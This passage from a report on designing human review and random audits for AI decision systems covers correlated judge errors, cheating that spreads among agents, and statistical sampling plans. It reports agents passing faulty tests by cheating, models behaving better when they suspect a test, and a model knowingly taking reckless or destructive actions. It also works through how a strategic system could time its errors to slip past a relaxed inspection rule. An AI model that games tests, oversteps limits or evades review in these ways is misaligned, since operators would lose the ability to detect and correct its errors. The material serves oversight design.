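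Jin and colleagues then asked each of the six models to judge the wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had produced each answer. They adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, and found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a model that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

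Models from different companies also share errors, though how many they share varies greatly with the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement among accurate models and among those from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), that study covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers.

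*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, though on different questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of this agreement may be due to the answer key. If the human raters followed an unwritten convention, every automated judge would seem to make the same mistake.

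By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding tasks. This low overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the models err independently. If two models each erred independently in 10% of cases, both would be wrong in only about 5% of the cases where at least one was wrong.

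Song tested directly whether adding a second model finds more errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from a third company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

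A second model is therefore worth having if it is capable, but the operator can't reliably estimate the pair's combined miss rate by multiplying the two individual rates. The operator should test the pair on errors the decision-making system actually made, such as those found by random audits, because invented errors may be easier to recognize. The reviewer should also work from the original rules and records. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a separate checker loses much of its independence if it reads the first system's reasoning or reuses its tests.

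### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up misconduct from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task if they couldn't complete it.

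In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and made one agent in each network cheat in every round. Each of the others could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

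Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, they kept the share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%, but they helped much less once the system had labeled a cheat as accepted.

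After a confirmed case, the operator should therefore also review connected agents, meaning those that read the offender's work, share its memory or took over its tasks. If 100 of 1,000 agents had a cheating neighbor and the rates were the same as in Vaid's networks, reviewing those 100 would find about 44 cheaters, while reviewing 100 at random would find about six. The operator should also remove the offending work from shared records, although Vaid hasn't tested whether removal stops cheating from spreading.

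The widening has to happen quickly because a cheat can spread before anyone has reviewed it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that spread through a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every accepted proof. Agents that looked there for good examples found fraudulent proofs instead. The operator therefore needs software that can freeze such a library as soon as somebody confirms a case. Vaid also mentions a study in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but lacked the tools to stop it. Such reports could be useful alerts if they also reached the operator.

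Contagion may not fully explain the cheating. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the Cooperative AI Foundation, cautions that in a real incident in 2026, the agents that found each other's messages may already have been looking for ways to cheat. If so, connected agents would still be good candidates for review, but cleaning the shared records would do less to stop them. How an agent responds to a teammate's cheating also depends on the model. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

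### Defenses against a system that may be strategic

The operator should build risk scores from records that the system can't write or edit. A bank can take the amount and recipient of a payment from its own ledger, and a software company can take the list of changed files from the file system. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating an AI system's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and protecting the software that records and displays them as carefully as other critical security systems. The system's reports about itself can still be useful if low confidence can raise a case's chance of review and high confidence never lowers that chance below a fixed minimum.

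As with human violators, the random draw should come only after the decision is fixed. The system first records its decision and the evidence for it in a log it can't change, and then separate software makes the random draw that determines whether a person will review the case.

Reviewed and unreviewed cases should also look the same to the system, with the same instructions, tools and data. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. By one Anthropic measure, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With that line, Claude Fable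 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

Random audits of real decisions meet this condition more easily than staged tests do, because reviewers can examine ordinary work after it is finished. If an operator needs staged cases, careful design can help make them hard to distinguish from real ones. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that the models they studied were near chance at telling the simulated scenarios from real deployment data. Models have become better at noticing tests since then, so an operator would have to repeat that check for each new version.

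Finally, the operator can reopen a small random sample of old decisions and investigate each one for hours instead of minutes. By then the consequences are known, and reviewers may have better tools or know of faults that nobody suspected at the time. These delayed audits can't prevent the original harm, and they require records that nobody has deleted or altered. But they can expose a problem that every quick review missed, and a system making a decision can't predict what reviewers will be able to detect a year later.

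A confirmed incident is a good reason for a delayed audit of many more records. After four incidents in which Claude acted on the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since finding all four known cases is consistent with a search that catches as few as 47% of such incidents. The reviewer was from the same family of models as the systems under review, so it may have shared their blind spots. A human check of a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared would make the result more convincing.

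### Do present systems mostly err honestly?

Many known errors have ordinary causes. In the four incidents at Anthropic, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. Souly and colleagues tested four leading models for deliberate sabotage by having them work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, and confirmed no instances.

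Rein adds that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misconduct, because recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This support is weaker than it seems, because investigators can study only the incidents that somebody noticed, which wouldn't include well-concealed ones.

Automated agents sometimes break rules knowingly but without pursuing a hidden aim. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Agents in Vaid's experiments also broke a rule in their instructions, and often gave as their reason that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid cautions that written reasoning can omit the real causes of behavior, but the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat support the same explanation.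 These agents were trying to complete their assigned task, but their misconduct still matters for review because an agent that breaks rules to finish a task may also treat a reviewer as an obstacle.

An operator can test its own system for strategic behavior by deliberately varying whether the system is told to expect a review. It tells the system that a person will check a random half of its low-risk cases, then has people review samples from both halves without knowing which cases were announced. If the errors aren't strategic, the announcement should make little difference. If errors are much rarer in the announced half, the system behaves differently when told to expect a check. That alone wouldn't prove a hidden aim, since the announcement might just make the system work more carefully, as it might a person. But it would mean that the error rate in announced reviews can't be used to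 estimate the error rate in other cases.

The test requires more reviews when errors are rare. If the announcement halved an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers would need about 40,000 cases from each half to find some 40 errors in one and 20 in the other. That would take the whole review budget in the running example for 40 days. An operator would do better to test a type of decision that goes wrong more often. Results from low-risk cases could not show how the system would behave in the rare case where a violation would achieve much more, so a person must still approve grave actions beforehand.

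## Dividing the review budget and changing it as results come in

In the running example, 1,000 of the million daily decisions are wrong, and the operator can review 2,000 decisions a day. A reasonable starting plan gives 300 reviews to mandatory cases, 1,000 to the cases where a review would prevent the most harm, 200 to anomalies and 500 to a random audit.

### What each part of the budget catches

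Suppose that one in 100 mandatory cases is wrong and one in ten anomalies is wrong. Among the ranked cases, the first 500 contain 180 errors, the next 500 contain 100, and the 1,000 after those contain 120. Together, these are the 400 errors that reviewers found when they used the whole budget on the highest-scoring cases.

| Part | Reviews | Errors caught per day, perfect reviewers | Errors caught per day, reviewers who miss half | Catches lost by halving the part, perfect reviewers |
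|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 300 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ranked by value | 1,000 | 280 | 140 | 100 |
| Anomalies | 200 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Random | 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2,000 | about 304 | about 152 | |

The mandatory reviews catch only three errors a day. But if each of those would cost $100,000 and an ordinary error costs $500, the mandatory reviews prevent $300,000 of losses a day, compared with $140,000 for the ranked reviews. The operator also learns from the mandatory reviews how often the software gets its most serious decisions wrong. Halving them would let 1.5 serious errors a day take effect, and would break the law wherever it requires a person to decide. The operator can safely shrink this part of the budget only by forbidding some of the actions or limiting the damage they can do.

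The ranked reviews catch the most errors and show whether the score's precision has dropped. Halving them loses 100 catches instead of 140, because the 500 cases still reviewed are the ones ranked most likely to be errors. Halving the anomaly reviews loses only about six catches on an ordinary day, but the loss is much larger if one of the dropped alerts was the only sign of a new fault affecting 300 decisions.

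The random audit catches one error every two days, so halving it would lose only about one catch every four days. However, the upper limit on the error rate after a day when the audit finds no errors would double from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the operator would take about twice as long to notice a rise. If the 250 freed reviews went to the ranked part instead, people would catch about 40 more errors a day. A manager judged by the number of catches will therefore always have a reason to cut the audit.

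The whole plan catches about 96 fewer errors a day than reviewing only the highest-scoring decisions. In return, the operator stops the grave errors, has a chance of noticing new patterns and can estimate how many errors remain.

Reviewers who miss half the errors also weaken the audit, because 500 reviews that find no errors then provide only as much evidence as 250 perfect reviews. To measure the miss rate, the operator can replace the 20 lowest-ranked cases each day with seeded test cases. Reviewers would catch about three fewer real errors a day, but the operator would have a sample of 100 within a week. If the reviewers do miss half, a second person could check each mandatory case. This would stop another 0.75 grave errors a day, worth $75,000, provided the two reviewers' misses are independent. The 300 extra reviews would replace reviews at the bottom of the ranked part, where the same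 reviewers would have caught about 27 errors, worth roughly $14,000.

### Reading the random audit

On most days, the audit of 500 decisions will find no errors, and finding one is also normal. The table gives the upper limit for three possible results and how often each would occur if the true error rate stayed at 0.1%.

| Errors in 500 | 95% upper limit on the error rate | How often at a true rate of 0.1% | Response |
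|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 61% of days | Continue, and don't relax review because of one clean day |
| 1 | 0.95% | 30% of days | Find the cause and look for similar cases |
| 3 | 1.55% | 1.3% of days | Draw a second sample and look for a shared cause |

Two errors, which would occur on about one day in 13, call for the same response as one. Three or more would occur by chance about five times a year, so they justify a closer look, but not an immediate shutdown unless one of the errors is grave.

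The operator has to write the rule for the second sample beforehand. If people keep drawing cases until the result looks acceptable, they will eventually get a lucky sample. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about testing changes an agent proposes to itself, allows more sampling only if the tester planned it in advance or uses a method designed for repeated checks.

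For example, the rule could require reviewers to check another 1,000 random decisions from the same day, and the operator to tighten review if four or more are errors. The operator has to judge the second sample on its own, because the three errors in the first sample prompted it. If the true error rate were still 0.1%, this test would give a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate had risen to 0.5%, the test would detect the rise about 73% of the time. Reviewers would have to skip a day's ranked cases to check the second sample, and so would miss about 280 errors.

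Over 30 days, the audit covers 15,000 decisions and finds about 15 errors, which puts the error rate between roughly 0.06% and 0.16%. The operator can also check how many of those 15 errors fall in the ranked part, which should contain 28% of all errors, or about four of the 15. If it contains one or none, the score has probably deteriorated and needs new training data, since a sound score would produce that result about 5% of the time.

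### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories faced the problem of when to tighten and relax inspection long before software made decisions. In 1943, the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for items that come off a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Check every item until *i* in a row are good.
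2. Then check only a random fraction *f*. As soon as one of the checked items is bad, go back to the first step.

If each item has a chance *p* of being bad, the average share that people inspect is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

Suppose *i* is 100, *f* is 5% and *p* is 1%. Getting 100 good items in a row takes an average of 173 inspections. The sampling that follows lasts for an average of 2,000 items, of which people inspect 100. They therefore inspect 273 of every 2,173 items, or 12.6%, as the formula gives. The share rises steeply as quality falls:

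| Share of items that are bad | Share inspected | Share still bad after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |

Dodge's plan is attractive because it limits the damage even when nobody knows *p*. With these settings, on average, no more than about 1.5% of items are still bad after inspection, whatever percentage of bad items the factory makes, as long as that percentage stays constant. This assumes that inspectors recognize every bad item and replace it with a good one. If they miss half, a factory that makes 5% bad items will ship about 4% bad items instead of 0.5%, partly because inspectors reach 100 apparently good items much sooner.

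Returning to full inspection after a single bad item can be disruptive. Dodge and a colleague later proposed continuing to sample unless a second bad item turns up soon after the first. Other plans lower the share of items inspected in stages, for example from 20% to 4% to 0.8%. When an inspector finds a bad item, these plans return to the previous stage or to full inspection.

Hryniewicz also reports that if the error rate never changes, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything or nothing. The two cost the same when the error rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the difference between the cost of a missed error and the cost of fixing a caught one. If a review costs $5, a missed error $505 and a fix $5, that rate is 1%. At a steady 0.1%, random reviews would pay for themselves through the errors they caught only if a missed error cost at least $5,000 more than a fix. The random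 audit is therefore worth paying for mainly because the error rate may change, or may not be what the operator believes.

### Switching rules for batches

Inspection standards apply similar rules to batches. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. Inspectors draw a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. They begin with normal inspection and change its strictness as follows:

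| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive batches pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to stopped | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |

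After a stop, inspection can resume only once the producer has corrected the problem, and it resumes at the tightened level.

The international successor to this standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps the same structure and adds a step in which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from a producer with consistently good quality. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, expects this step to save resources and reduce costs. Under the ISO rules, a running score must reach 30 before inspectors change from normal to reduced inspection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

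The operator could treat each day as a batch that fails if the random audit finds three or more errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, two failures within five days would be very unlikely. If the rate rose to 0.4%, there would be about an even chance of two failures in the first five days. To tighten review, the operator could double the random audit to 1,000 decisions and hold decisions of the types that failed until a person has reviewed them. To relax it, the operator could cut the audit to 250 but should keep the mandatory reviews at 300.

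A run of clean batches may not be enough reason to review less. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, allows a return from tightened to normal inspection only if the producer has also corrected the cause of the defects. Errors found outside the sample should also affect the amount of review. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, gives an invented example in which a software team checks 15% of the tests that an AI system writes. The two tests it samples are correct, but a faulty one outside the sample turns up later, so the team raises the share it checks to 25%.

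### Why these rules fail for AI decisions

Dodge assumed that every item is equally likely to be bad, whether or not the one before it was. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, call such a process "in statistical control". But AI errors often come in clusters. Suppose a bug causes 300 wrong decisions in ten minutes while people review a random 0.2% of decisions. They have only a 45% chance of drawing at least one of the 300. If they do draw one and then check the next 100 decisions, the bug may already be over. They would then find no errors and return to sampling, with most of the 300 undiscovered.

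After finding a bad decision, reviewers therefore need to check earlier decisions as well as later ones. In one variant by Derman and colleagues, inspectors check the whole segment of production in which they found the bad item. For AI decisions, the segment should include cases with the same cause as well as those decided at about the same time. The operator should also keep separate records for each kind of decision, as the ISO standard requires for each producer and production process. If reviewers find no errors in a month of refunds, the operator still shouldn't relax the review of account closures, even if the same model makes both decisions.

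Full inspection is usually impossible at this scale. *MIL-STD-1916* permits continuous sampling only if the process is capable of stable quality and there are enough people and equipment "to permit 100 percent inspection when required". With *f* at 0.2% and *i* at 100, Dodge's plan would require about 2,200 reviews a day at an error rate of 0.1%, but about 253,000 if the rate jumped to 5%. The operator instead has to hold the affected decisions, stop automating them or return to an earlier version of the software.

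An update to the model also restarts the count of batches. The 1989 standard requires each batch to be produced under essentially the same conditions. Lonkar recommends also treating changes to the prompt, data preparation, validation rules or risk threshold as new versions, because each can alter the outcome. An operator that updates its software every week would never accumulate ten daily batches from one version, so would never qualify for reduced inspection. It could release updates less often, or test each one on a small share of decisions before using it for the rest.

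A strategic system with access to the rule could wait for review to relax before making errors. With *i* = 100 and *f* = 5%, it could make 100 correct decisions during full inspection, then only wrong ones until a reviewer samples one. On average, the reviewer would catch the 20th wrong decision and miss the first 19. The system could then repeat the cycle, leaving 19 of every 120 decisions, or 15.8%, wrong and uncorrected. This is more than ten times the 1.5% that Dodge's plan allows under his assumptions.

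Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without those assumptions, although not the one Dodge specified. That limit is (1 − *f*) / (1 + *if*), which gives the same 15.8%. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case unrealistic because it requires an "evil demon" who knows the stage of inspection. An AI system might know the stage if it can read the review records or notice which of its decisions people delay.

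The best protection is a minimum rate of random audits that never depends on past results, with both the rate and the random selection hidden from the system. The operator can still move reviews between the ranked decisions and the anomalies. If the operator also reduces the rate of random audits, it should do so at unpredictable times and never go below the minimum.

### When more cases arrive than people can review

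Automated monitors can flag far more cases than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. An automated reviewer often checks the flagged transcripts first. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people see at most about 0.0001% of the agents' activity. At OpenAI, only 0.001% to 0.01% of its coding agents' internal sessions were escalated for review.

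*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) examines how institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals could handle a surge of AI-assisted submissions. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Review remains thorough only while reviewers have enough hours to give every submission the time it needs. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

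Naito proposes a firm cap on the hours that reviewers work, rather than on the number of cases. The institution uses its own records to find the workload at which missed defects and wrong approvals begin to rise, and sets the cap below it. If the operator's 2,000 daily reviews take six minutes each, they fill 200 hours. When cases become more complicated and take eight minutes, reviewers should complete 1,500 a day instead of hurrying through 2,000. The 500 dropped reviews can come from the bottom of the ranked part.

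The cap protects reviewers from overload but doesn't stop the queue from growing. Suppose 400 mandatory cases arrive each day and people can review 300. After 30 days, 3,000 cases are waiting, and a new one waits ten days. If the excess lasts only five days, the queue peaks at 500 and clears once arrivals fall below 300. If the excess is permanent, the operator has three options.

One option is to slow or stop the automation. A patent office can't control how many people apply, but a company can limit how many large payments its own software proposes. It could pause new proposals once 600 cases are waiting, which keeps the review delay to two days. This is the safest choice for serious decisions, although customers have to wait and the company loses some of the benefit of automating.

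The operator can also cap the queue and decide in advance what happens to cases that don't fit. Naito suggests quotas for each submitter, or lotteries. The operator can drop the lowest-value ranked cases, as long as those cases still have some chance of a random audit. If a mandatory case doesn't fit, the default should be to refuse or hold the action. Lonkar likewise recommends that a timeout or failed check send a case to review or quarantine, never to automatic processing. Those cases also take up review hours, so a technical fault that causes 5,000 timeouts can overwhelm the queue.

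The remaining option is to release some mandatory cases without review and state the risk. If the operator releases 100 a day and one in 100 is wrong, it accepts an average of one grave error a day, or $100,000 in expected daily losses. A named manager should approve that figure and the date when unreviewed releases will end. This option isn't available where the law requires a person to decide.

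If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time until overload.

Naito's fuller design combines a limit on submissions per person with extra waiting time for unusually long or complicated ones. In simulations, it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The advantage usually disappeared if submitters learned to get around the complexity rule within about six years, and Naito thinks they might do so in one or two. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and nobody has tried the design. The argument for capping hours is stronger because it follows from simple arithmetic, but each institution would have to work out from its own records where to set the cap.

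### Records for an outside examiner

An outside examiner should be able to reconstruct why a person did or didn't review any given decision. Lonkar lists much of what the operator should keep for each case: an unalterable identifier for the source document, the versions of the model, prompt and risk policy, the threshold, the reason for sending the case to review or letting it through, the reviewer's action with its time, and any later correction. To judge the whole plan, the examiner also needs:

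- the complete list of decisions, including those nobody reviewed, with each one's chance of selection
- the random numbers behind each draw, and proof that the operator fixed them beforehand
- the written rules for tightening, relaxing and drawing second samples, with the date of every change and the results that led to it
- the daily number of cases that arrived, waited, expired or went through without review, with the hours reviewers worked
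- the results of seeded test cases, including the ones reviewers missed
- the name of whoever accepted each stated risk, and the estimate they relied on

The log should also distinguish a failed test from an inconclusive one. Both may lead the operator to keep the current software, but only a failed test shows that the new version is worse. If the log records both as "not approved", the examiner can't tell whether the operator found a problem or just needed a larger sample.

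The examiner can test these records by repeating the random draw for a few days and checking that each selected case has a result. Suppose the operator reports no errors in 480 reviews on a day when the draw selected 500 cases. If the 20 missing cases are like the others, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.6%. But if reviewers set them aside because they looked difficult, all 20 could be wrong, which would make the sample's error rate 4%. The examiner should ask for those 20 cases first.
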